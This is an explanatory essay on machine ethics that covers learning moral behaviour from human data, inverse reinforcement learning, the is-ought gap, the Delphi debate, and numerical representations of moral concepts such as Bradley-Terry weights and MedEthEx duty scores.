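# Learning moral behaviour from observed people: the difficulties of modelling morality from data

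## What it means to learn moral behaviour from people

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots act in morally acceptable ways. A machine that learns moral behaviour from people takes its standards of conduct from moral data, which are records of what people do, choose or say when right and wrong are at stake. The main alternative is for designers to write the standards in advance as rules.

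"Moral behaviour" has a modest sense in this field. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) described the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents, and put off the question of whether a machine could ever really be one. The reasons were practical. Allen's credit card was refused at a petrol pump on a drive from Texas to California because the card company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious. The refusal was minor, but the paper asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. It also asked whether a good household robot should rush to a stranger's aid when this delays its owner's errands. Designers can try to answer that question with rules or by observing what people do.

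### Writing rules and learning from cases

Researchers divide approaches to building moral machines into top-down and bottom-up. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) introduced the division, and *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) explains it in more detail. In a top-down design, an ethical theory or a set of principles controls how the system evaluates each possible action. Examples might be utilitarianism, which ranks actions by the total well-being they produce, or the golden rule, or the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. In a bottom-up design, the system starts without a theory and acquires its standards through experience.

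Wallach used "bottom-up" broadly, to cover both simulated evolution and systems that explore on their own and receive rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. Later authors often use the term more narrowly. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes bottom-up machines as ones that observe human behaviour in actual situations, without any formal rules or moral philosophy. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) applies the term to systems that use machine learning to predict human moral judgements. Moral data belong to this narrower sense, in which machines learn from people.

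Asimov's laws show why builders looked for something other than rules. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law; and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Asimov wrote stories for decades about how these laws fail, such as when two people give a robot contradictory orders or when it knows too little about human motives to tell harm from help. Wallach cites Roger Clarke, who reviewed the stories and suggested that an engineer might well conclude that rules are a poor way to build a moral robot.

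Philosophers' principles have similar problems. Allen, Wallach and Smit complained that such principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that the consequences of any action go on without limit, so no computer can add them up. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) observed in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that a machine follows its rules strictly, so every exception has to be written into the rule, which becomes extremely long. "Help a stranger in need" would have to specify what counts as need, how much delay is too much, and what to do when two strangers need help at once. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the lack of a widely accepted ethical theory as the main obstacle to simply programming one in.

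Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, argue that rules and virtues are too abstract to apply without a great deal of human effort, and that a model trained on examples can help with dilemmas that nobody foresaw. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trace this approach to a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which they interpret as building an account of ethics from many people's moral opinions. They add that Rawls later wanted to work from theory as well as from people's opinions, so that theory could correct common opinion where it is unjust.

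A system that learns moral behaviour from data is less predictable than one that follows fixed guidelines, and harder to check. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a learning system may pick up the wrong rule, or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that engineers have long formally verified programs that reason with explicit symbols, but that formal proof about a purely learned system may be beyond current methods, so they may have to rely on testing.

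Many projects mix theory with data. The kidney exchange project, on matching donors with patients, first asked members of the public which features of a patient are morally relevant. Their answers gave the system a small amount of theory that came from the public instead of from a philosopher.

### Three kinds of moral data

Data about people's moral behaviour can record their actions, their choices between described options, or their moral judgements. A shopper who notices that the cashier has given ten pounds too much change and returns it has performed an action, and a record of it would contain only what happened at the till. A patient who ticks on a clinic questionnaire that the next appointment should go to the person in more pain, rather than the person who has waited longer, has chosen between described options. Researchers use the term preference elicitation for collecting such choices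 to find out what someone values. A parent who tells a child that it is wrong to read a sister's diary has made a moral judgement, which is a statement about an act and may not match how the parent behaves.

When a shopper returns ten pounds they could have kept, the act is good evidence that something mattered more to them than the money, but the record does not show whether it was honesty or the camera above the till. Researchers can change one detail of a questionnaire at a time to see which details matter, but respondents give up nothing by ticking a box. Judgements are cheap to collect and cover almost anything that people can put into words.

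### Three ways to learn from them

Suppose a commuter is hurrying to catch a train when a stranger's shopping bag splits open on the pavement. Stopping to help would take a few minutes, and the commuter would miss the train.

In imitation learning, a builder would film many such commuters and record, moment by moment, the situation (where the stranger is, how soon the train leaves) and what the commuter did next. Each recorded sequence is called a demonstration. Training adjusts a model until it produces the actions that people took in similar situations. The model outputs an action, to stop or to walk on, but contains no account of what the action was for.

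Inverse reinforcement learning can start from the same film. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer usually supplies the reward function, the rule that gives each situation or act a number as its reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers from people's actions the reward function that would explain them. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) gives the example of a robot that watches a person demonstrate a task and learns the reward function while imitating the person.

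Suppose the commuters stopped to help when it would delay them by five minutes, but walked on when it would delay them by twenty. If they were weighing the help against their own time, helping was worth between five and twenty minutes to them. A machine with that estimate can decide whether to help a stranger on the far platform who appears in none of the films, provided it can work out that reaching and helping the stranger would take four minutes. If it would take ten, the estimate is too wide to decide the case, and the builder needs more films.

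Assigning a numerical value to helping also favours consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* points out that steering a machine by the numerical value of outcomes fits naturally with this view. A commuter who stops to help because of a promise, without considering the time it takes, fits this approach less easily.

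A model can be trained on labelled judgements or choices without film. To collect judgements, the builder writes a description, such as "walking past a stranger whose shopping has spilled, to catch a train", and asks people for a verdict. Their answer, perhaps "rude", is the label. To collect choices, the builder describes two options, such as the commuter helping and arriving late or walking on, and the label is the option people pick. After training on enough labelled descriptions, the model outputs a verdict or a predicted choice for new ones. Someone still has to connect that output to the robot's actions, because the model itself does not act.

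Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, studied something close to the commuter's problem in an online cooking game. Each of 300 adults in the United States controlled a cook who earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered within a 60-second round. A second cook, run by the computer, worked in the next kitchen and had to walk much farther to fetch onions. The player could leave an onion on a shared counter for that cook, but this left less time for the player's own soups. From the first round the researchers extracted 2,958 short records, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it down. The player gave the onion away in 476 of them (16%).

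Helping is a minority habit in these figures, so an imitator that ignored everything else about the situation and copied the most common action would never help, while one that reproduced the frequencies would help with about one onion in six.

Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning. They described each moment of a cooking game with 18 numbers, including the cook's distance from the stove and whether an onion lay on the shared counter, and trained reward functions to turn those numbers into a single value. They trained one function on the records of the 110 players who identified as Latino and another on those of the 190 who identified as White. The Latino players had shared 0.24 onions per delivered soup, against 0.14 for the White players, and their reward function assigned a higher value to an onion on the shared counter. When the researchers rearranged the kitchens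 into six new layouts, the function from the Latino players still favoured sharing more than the other did, without further training.

The researchers call this a proof of concept. They chose the 18 numbers by hand for this one game, and players lost only points by helping. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round, which supplied the training data.

It also matters whether people know they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that people act differently when they mean to show a task than when they simply do it, and that standard inverse reinforcement learning programs learn better from the showing. This is useful for teaching a program to cook, but the benefit is less clear for morals, since a commuter who is giving a lesson in kindness may stop to help more readily than they would on an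 ordinary morning.

### From case files to language models

For most of the twentieth century, the morality of machines was a subject for fiction. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, and in 1992 Peter Danielson published work on virtuous robots for virtual games. Some of the earliest systems to use cases came from engineering. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley wrote a program that evaluated new situations using past ones from the files of an American engineers' ethics board. The board had analysed and published 400 situations, involving matters such as gifts, plagiarism and conflicts of interest. The labels for this kind of work are loose. Zhong and colleagues list it among the approaches based on examples, while Tolmeijer and colleagues class it as top-down.

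Researchers held a first symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and the contributions already included a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. But few researchers pursued learning for years afterwards. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed the field's implemented systems and proposals, with examples from 1994 to 2018, and found that most authors worked top-down and only about 10% relied on learning alone.

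The internet let researchers collect moral judgements on a much larger scale. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, gathered over 40 million decisions. Other researchers used written situations. The SCRUPLES collection contains 32,000 real-life ethical situations, and Jiang and colleagues trained their system Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday acts.

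Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, made it partly unnecessary to collect moral data deliberately. The text is full of people who blame, excuse and advise one another, and a model that predicts it well absorbs a good deal of their moral judgement. Nobody selected these people or asked them all the same question. Developers usually then train the model on people's choices between pairs of answers, which reintroduces more orderly moral data. Researchers still use the old vocabulary for these methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), for example, sorts the ways of teaching morality to language models into bottom-up, top-down and hybrid.

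### The difficulties in order

A builder who wants a robot to treat strangers as people do usually has to decide first whether it should copy what people do, what they think is right, or what is actually right. Commuters, for example, often walk past a stranger who needs help and say afterwards that they should have stopped, and they may be wrong in what they did or in what they said. The builder must then represent need, kindness and the burden of helping as numbers that a model can use. Someone also has to choose which commuters to record and where, because recordings from a city station at rush hour may differ from those made at a village station on a Sunday.

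Once the records exist, the builder has to find out whether people who tick "I would stop" really do stop, and whether someone who answers the same question differently a week later was careless or changed their mind. The number of examples needed depends on how reliable those answers are. Inferring the values behind the actions is also difficult, because a single act, such as stopping to pick up a stranger's oranges, fits many different motives. Finally, the trained model has to be tested on situations unlike those in its records, where people may not agree on the correct answer.

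## Deciding what to copy: conduct, judgement or right action

A builder who trains a machine on moral data has to choose whether it should reproduce people's conduct, reproduce their moral judgements, or aim at right action. Right action is what people ought to do, even if most of them neither do it nor think they should.

Suppose a woman discovers that her brother, who works at the same company, has used forged receipts to take $20,000 from the travel budget. A builder finds 100 people who have been in her position, of whom 30 reported their relative and 70 kept quiet. When the builder asks the same people whether someone in that position should report the fraud, 80 say yes. At least 50 of them must therefore have kept quiet even though they think people should report.

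A machine that copied the most common conduct would keep quiet about the brother, and one that copied the most common judgement would report him. Neither number shows what the woman ought to do. Some people think that fraud harms her colleagues and that a family tie is no excuse, while others think she owes her brother a loyalty she would not owe a stranger.

### What language models answer about reporting a relative

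*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases like this one. Each prompt described someone who witnesses a wrong committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The wrongs were assault, burglary and fraud at four levels of severity. The mildest fraud added $20 to an expense claim, and the worst added $20,000 to a department's travel budget.

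Every prompt ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the wrong, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it. The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. The researchers wrote 27 versions for each combination of question, severity and closeness by varying the crime, the scenario and the words for the relationship, which made 3 × 4 × 4 × 27 = 1,296 prompts.

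On average, the models answered that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases and that they would report in more than 90%, but they predicted that people would report in only about half. For all three questions, the models favoured reporting more often when the crime was worse and less often when the relationship with the offender was closer. Closeness had little effect on their answers about what is right but a large effect on their predictions of what people do. For example, when the offender was a best friend stealing valuables from a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right and that people would not do it. It cited justice and harm to others for the first answer, and loyalty and betrayal for the second.

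A builder who uses such a model therefore chooses a target by wording the question, perhaps without noticing. The researchers suggest that the training a model receives after learning from text may push its answers towards what people should do. They compared four versions of OLMo, an open model, and found that the gap varied with model size and the type of later training. All four had received some later training, though, so the comparison does not show how large the gap would be without it.

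As a small check against human answers, four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and all four agreed on 61% of them. The models ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the annotators, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, but their reporting rates differed from the annotators' by 23 or 25 percentage points on average (the main text and the appendix give different figures). The researchers wanted to validate the models' predictions of human behaviour, but they asked the annotators whether each case *should* be reported, so the answers were moral judgements. Nobody in the study faced a real offender. The experiment is good evidence that models answer "should" and "would" questions differently, but it does not show that half of all witnesses report.

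### The missing premise

A builder who copies conduct because it is right relies on an argument like this:

1. Most people keep quiet when a close relative commits fraud.
2. Therefore, it is right to keep quiet when a close relative commits fraud.

The first statement is about how people behave and the second about how they should behave. David Hume observed in 1739 that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, and Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that it affects every method of learning values from data, including inverse reinforcement learning.

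Copying people's judgements instead of their conduct still does not establish which actions are right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, count "Many people find deception to be unethical" as a descriptive statement and "Lying is unethical" as a normative one. Similarly, "80 people out of 100 think the woman should report her brother" is a descriptive statement about those people.

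The argument is valid only with an added premise such as "whatever most people do is right". Kim and colleagues concede that a similar premise, that machines ought to have our values no matter what, would have the same effect. But they argue that the original problem then returns, because one can ask what justifies the new premise.

A builder who assumes that whatever most people do is right must also accept other consequences. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three authors, cites research showing that most people cheat a little. On the builder's assumption, a machine that cheats a little is behaving well. If 70 people out of 100 keep quiet about a relative's fraud this year and only 40 do next year, keeping quiet changes from right to wrong, although nothing about fraud or families has changed. Anyone who campaigns against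 a common practice is also mistaken until most people have joined them.

A weaker and more plausible premise is that most people's moral judgements are usually right. Many builders probably rely on something like it. To check it, a builder would have to compare people's judgements with the correct answers. That is feasible in easy cases, such as whether it is wrong to beat up a stranger for fun, but in hard cases the builder is collecting judgements because people disagree about the correct answers.

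A company could also stop claiming that its machine acts rightly and aim instead for behaviour that its customers find acceptable. Survey data are directly relevant to that aim. But "the machine should do what customers accept" is still a claim about what should happen, and it would allow the machine to discriminate wherever customers approve of discrimination.

Spizzirri adds that one recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the machine, and claims that no amount of extra behavioural data can show which. That seems too strong. A builder who asked the woman more questions could find out whether she had misunderstood or had answered on a whim, but could not learn from her answers whether her considered view is correct.

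A builder could try to get round the gap by assuming a moral framework and using data only to fill in its numbers. For instance, the builder might assume that people have a utility function (a rule that ranks all outcomes on one scale) and estimate it from their choices. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap, because the assumption is itself a moral commitment. It implies that loyalty to a brother and honesty towards an employer can be traded against each other at some rate, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied for many of our values. The same objection applies to a reward function. Moving the gap still helps, though, because other people can now see the assumption and dispute it.

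### Majorities and luck

Génova and colleagues argue in *Do androids dream of being good people?* that learning ethics from data reduces it to imitating the majority. Their main example is the data from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. They point out that people who work with such data want to avoid prejudice even when most respondents share it, which would make no sense if the majority determined what is right. They also ask how parents would react if a government put "boys and girls must imitate the majority" into the school curriculum.

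They compare moral learning with chess. A program can learn good chess by copying grandmasters, even without a definition of winning, because people have already identified the good players. A researcher running a moral survey has to decide whether to include sadists, and leaving them out means applying a moral standard before collecting any answers.

The charge holds for a system that takes the most common answer as correct, but a machine can also learn from a minority or learn how opinion divides. Learning from people may still be useful despite the example of the sadists, because recognising a sadist takes much less moral knowledge than deciding whether the woman should report her brother. A builder might use that simpler knowledge to choose the people a machine learns from in harder cases.

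A related objection, made by Olson (2022) in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, is that a machine that takes all its norms from data has correct norms only when it is lucky enough to receive correct data. The same machine would have learned the opposite norms if the data had been reversed. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Microsoft released it in 2016 and withdrew it the same day, after users had taught it to repeat abuse.

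To test this, Olson proposes training a system on ordinary norms, such as "you should not hit others with a bat", and then training it again on the same norms with the verdicts reversed. Its answers about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, ought to change, because only other people's expectations support them, while its answers about hitting people ought to stay the same. Olson expects a purely data-driven system to fail and recommends that designers give the system a few very general moral principles it can use to reject bad lessons.

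Olson also raises the objection that the principles in this proposal come from whoever encodes them, so the machine would still be taking someone's word, the designer's instead of a Twitter user's. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of one society, but takes the objection seriously. The test has a similar limit, because a machine with a bad principle built in would also keep its answers when the data changed. Researchers would discover the mistake only by comparing those answers with verdicts they already trusted.

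### The dispute over Delphi

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on people's moral judgements to take a short description of an act and return a verdict such as "It's wrong". They presented it as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues criticised it within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and extended their critique in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022).

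They argue that a system that outputs moral judgements is normative, whatever its authors call it, because a moral judgement prescribes how things ought to be. They also think that the two aims, describing people's views and deriving a single standard, place conflicting demands on the training data. A collection that describes people's views should include conflicting ones, but those conflicts become contradictions if the machine is supposed to derive a single standard from it.

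Talat and colleagues then consider what training can achieve. A system like Delphi learns by minimising a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers that people actually wrote. Suppose that ten annotators consider the woman who keeps quiet about her brother. Seven call her silence wrong and three call it acceptable. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of p, the loss is

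−7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is about 6.1 when the model gives "It's wrong" a probability of 0.7, 7.6 at 0.9, and 9.5 at 0.3. It is lowest at 0.7, which matches the annotators' split. A model that leans towards the view of the three annotators in the minority does worse in training, even if they are right. Talat and colleagues conclude that such a model can at best mimic the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. If the model returns only its most probable answer, a user will see "It's wrong" and won't know that three annotators disagreed.

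Averaging many opinions works for some questions. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. They call it a category error to treat morality this way, since the ox has one weight that anyone can verify. Some philosophers would reply that moral questions have correct answers too. Even if they do, averaging helps only when some people guess too high and others too low. It cannot remove a prejudice that most people share, such as the hostility to Roma people that, according to Talat and colleagues, most of the population holds in some parts of Europe.

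Talat and colleagues also object that nobody can argue with Delphi as people argue with each other. Societies came to reject slavery because people argued against accepted views, and Talat and colleagues believe that this kind of argument is essential to ethics. An annotator can defend or withdraw a judgement, but Delphi combines many annotators' answers into new verdicts that perhaps none of them holds and for which none of them is answerable. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that are safe in the way a seat belt is safe, with people making the moral decisions. This approach suits a program that gives advice better than a household robot that has to act while its owner is out.

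Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later set out their position in more detail in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They describe Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of participants in the United States, not prescribing a "moral truth". They released the judgements without endorsing them as correct, and they do not consider Delphi ready to be an authority on everyday decisions. They had Delphi learn from examples partly to limit the influence of their own values, since anyone who writes principles for a machine must first decide which principles to consider.

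The distinction between describing and prescribing is sound, and a system could respect it by reporting that seven out of ten American annotators called an act wrong. Delphi's verdicts omit who the annotators were and how many agreed. The distinction also becomes hard to maintain once other software acts on the predictions. Researchers treated a predicted judgement as a reason to act when they used Delphi to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful actions.

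Jiang and colleagues went beyond description when they tested Delphi for prejudice. They assumed that every social group should have all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error. A purely descriptive test would have measured Delphi's agreement with its annotators. They accept that a system trained only on people's judgements will absorb shared prejudices, and recommend combining such judgements with principles.

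### Choosing better teachers

A machine could learn from admirable people instead of ordinary ones. Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose this in *The Virtuous Machine*, drawing on Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom through experience and by attending to those who already have it. The machine would observe moral exemplars in many situations, use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate their reward function, and learn to act on it.

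Berberich and Diepold suggest Plutarch's biographies, the Bible and reports about Muhammad as possible sources, and would let each culture choose its exemplars democratically. They acknowledge that these texts describe too few situations for a machine to learn from, and that many of those situations are unlike modern ones. A builder would need a modern equivalent, perhaps a large collection of recordings of ordinary volunteers in standard situations. They admit that the recordings would be only as good as the volunteers, though they expect people to behave better than usual when they know they are being recorded.

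This approach assumes that people can recognise a good person more reliably than a good act. That may be true, since a long life gives more evidence than one decision. But if a population elects its exemplars, the choice still reflects the majority's standards. The builder must also assume that an exemplar is admirable in the relevant respect. A woman whom everyone admires for her courage might protect a dishonest brother, while one admired for her honesty might report him.

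Another possibility is to collect the judgements people reach after careful thought. Jiang and colleagues point to Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two fit together. Someone might say that the woman should keep quiet about her brother but would have to report a stranger for the same fraud. On reflection, that person would either change one verdict or find a principle that justifies treating brothers differently. The builder would record only the final verdict.

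The evidence on reflection is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite research in which slow, analytical thinking often made people less likely to behave unethically, but also studies in which professional ethicists were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as everyone else. A builder who relies on reflective judgements has to assume that reflection corrects people's mistakes more often than it helps them find better excuses. Careful people may still disagree about the brother after reflecting, and then the builder needs another way to choose between their judgements.

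### Checking what the machine learns against principles

Kim and colleagues prefer to take the facts from data and the moral standard from philosophy. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), they argued that observation alone cannot yield genuine ethical principles. In a later paper, they explain how to combine data with a moral standard, using three principles. An agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way; the action must produce at least as much total benefit as any other ethical option; and it must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent.

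Their example of the first principle is a man who steals a watch from a shop display because he wants it and can get away with it. Kim and colleagues write the test for an agent a, with reasons C and action A, as

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The symbol ◇ₐ means that the agent can rationally believe what follows, and P means that what follows is physically possible. The part beginning with ∀x describes a world in which everyone who has these reasons acts on them. The rest adds that the agent still has the reasons and still acts. The thief fails the test because if everyone in his position stole, shops would improve their security and he could no longer get away with it.

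A builder could learn from data how shops would react, for instance by asking their owners. Likewise, an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip just to arrive sooner fails the test if motorists would start to ignore sirens once all ambulance drivers did the same. Observing motorists can settle whether they would. In both cases the data help to decide whether an act passes the test, but they do not determine what the test requires.

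The brother's fraud is harder to test. If the woman keeps quiet because he is her brother and because her silence will keep the fraud hidden, her plan may fail this first test. If all employees did the same, companies might audit every claim, and her silence would no longer hide the fraud. If her only reason is that he is her brother, the plan passes, since he remains her brother whatever other people do. The result depends on how someone states her reasons. Kim and colleagues want the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act, but a record of her conduct would show only that she did not report him.

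Their method also requires the machine to make moral decisions by explicit rules, because the tests apply to plans with stated reasons. Above all, the builder has to assume that the three principles are correct. Kim and colleagues briefly explain why they find the principles reasonable but leave their defence to moral philosophy, where people still dispute them.

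## Representing moral concepts as numbers

A learning program works with numbers, but no instrument measures need or fairness, so the builder has to find measurable substitutes. For a kidney patient, these might be the years of life a transplant would add, the number of people who depend on the patient, and the years the patient has waited. Each of these measurable properties is called a feature. Choosing the features settles part of the moral question, because the program cannot use information that nobody recorded.

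### A weighted sum of features

The simplest representation multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is how many points one more unit of the feature adds to a patient's score, and a negative weight subtracts points.

Builders usually set the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of patients and then finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This requires a rule that connects scores to choices. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For patients A and B with three features each, it is

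ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃)

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, and P(B) is the probability that they choose B. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is zero when the two choices are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. The right-hand side is the weighted sum of the differences between the patients.

Suppose that a builder has estimated the weights in this table from someone's earlier choices:

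| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Dependents | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Years waiting | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.3. The odds of choosing A are e^0.3, or about 1.35 to 1, so the model predicts that this person would choose A 57% of the time. If B had three dependents, the sum would be −0.5 and the prediction would fall to 38%.

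Anyone can read this model and challenge it. Its weights imply, for example, that one dependent counts as much as four extra years of life, and a hospital committee could reject that. But the model also assumes that a third dependent counts as much as the first, and that a dependent counts the same regardless of the patient's other features.

### Thresholds and shortcuts

To find out whether people reason like this, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). They asked each person which features matter, then presented three pairs of patients described by years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years waiting and past serious crimes. The interviewees explained their reasoning as they chose between the patients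 in each pair.

Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or treated features in some other non-linear way. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them argued that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. After the researchers mentioned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, several interviewees gave weight to waiting time only once it reached that range.

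Many people also dropped features to simplify the choice. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small, and based the decision on years of life. Another compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close.

No set of scores can reproduce that last rule in every case. Suppose "close" means within four years, and compare three patients: Ann would gain 20 years and has no dependents, Ben would gain 17 and has one, and Cara would gain 14 and has two. Ben beats Ann because their years are close and he has more dependents. Cara beats Ben for the same reason. But Ann beats Cara because a six-year difference is not close. Cara's score would have to be higher than Ben's, Ben's higher than Ann's, and Ann's higher than Cara's, which is impossible. Someone who saw this result might want to change the rule, so a builder should probably show them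 the result before copying the rule.

Some interviewees did add up points. When the researchers described five strategies, most people rated assigning weights and following if-then rules highest. Those who favoured weights could say which features mattered more but could not give precise numbers.

The study is small, and it records how people explain their choices, which may differ from how they make them. With only three choices per person, it also cannot show how often a weighted sum would wrongly predict which patient someone would choose. Keswani and colleagues argue that the process matters as well as the prediction, because people may not trust a machine that reaches their answer in a way they would reject.

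A threshold is easy to state and impossible to express with one fixed weight. Suppose someone thinks that a patient's drinking should count only above two drinks a day, and would take off 0.2 points for each drink beyond that. Patients who have no drinks and two drinks should then get the same score, which requires a weight of zero. A patient who has five should score lower, which requires a weight other than zero. The best a builder can do with one weight is compromise:

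| Drinks a day | Intended score | Weight of −0.12 on all drinks | Weight of −0.2 on drinks above two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The compromise in the third column gets the extremes right. But it predicts that this person would choose a non-drinker 56% of the time over an otherwise identical patient who has two drinks a day, when the two drinks should make no difference. It also predicts a 59% preference for a patient who has two drinks a day over one who has five, when the intended figure is 65%.

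The last column solves the problem by replacing "drinks" with a new feature, "drinks above two". The model stays readable, but somebody has to find the threshold, and has to do so for each person if people disagree about it. The questionnaire must also include patients close to the threshold on both sides. If every patient has either no drinks or five, the answers fit a threshold of two and a threshold of four equally well.

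### Scores for duties

Another approach is to score each possible act by how far it satisfies or violates each of several moral duties. MedEthEx, a 2006 program that advises health workers, does this for one kind of dilemma, in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The three duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The program scores each act on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

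Suppose a woman refuses an antibiotic that would save her life because of an irrational fear of pills. Her decision is not fully autonomous, so accepting it might score only +1 for autonomy. It might also score −2 for each of the other two duties. Trying again to change her mind might score −1 for autonomy and +2 for each of the others. Subtracting the scores for accepting from those for trying again gives −2 for autonomy and +4 for each of the other duties.

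MedEthEx compares such differences with minimum values it learned from examples. Its rule is to try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. The health worker should therefore try again. If the woman had refused after careful thought, because of a lifelong religious belief, accepting would score +2 for autonomy. The program would then recommend accepting her decision however much good the antibiotic would do. A weighted sum would not protect her choice, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it.

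The developers trained the program on four of the 18 possible cases, and its rule then gave the right answer in the other 14. They took the right answers from a published discussion by two bioethicists and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. The result is good for so little data, but it covers only one dilemma with two options.

A health worker can read the rule and cite it as a reason. However, most of the moral difficulty now lies in choosing the scores. If two doctors disagree about whether the woman's refusal is fully autonomous, one will score it +1 and the other +2, and that one-point difference reverses the advice. With only five levels, very different harms may also get the same score. The developers would add levels or duties when two cases have the same scores but need different answers, so again someone must already know the answers.

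### One number for each value

Duty scores suit a single decision. For an agent that acts over time, a builder can instead write a separate reward function for each value, so that each step earns a list, or vector, of rewards, one for each value. The agent adds up each value's rewards over the whole course of action, then combines the totals, weighting each by how much that value matters to a particular person.

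Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. A short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency, because of the time it takes, and −2.0 for sustainability, because of the fuel it burns. A motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver considers efficiency twice as important, so the weights are 2 and 1:

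City centre: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6

Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

The motorway scores higher overall because its large saving in fuel outweighs a small loss of time, even though time matters more to the driver.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units of measurement. If the builder measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would be −1.0 and −0.6. The totals would then be −4.6 for the city centre and −4.8 for the motorway, so the city route would win even with the same weights. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units. Minutes and litres are familiar units, but a builder who scores honesty and kindness has to invent both scales.

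This method separates what a value means from how much it matters. The researchers assume that people in a given setting roughly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. Their algorithms learn both the meanings and the weights from people's choices and behaviour. The assumption is reasonable for fuel consumption but riskier for fairness, which one member of a household might understand as an equal division of the chores and another as a balance of give and take. If their weights for fairness differ, the numbers do not show whether they disagree about its importance or its meaning.

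Adding up rewards also discards information about how unfairness is distributed across acts. Ten small unfair acts, each scoring −1, count as much as one gross injustice scoring −10. A builder can add a feature for the worst single act, but only after noticing that it matters.

### Prohibitions, missing units and context

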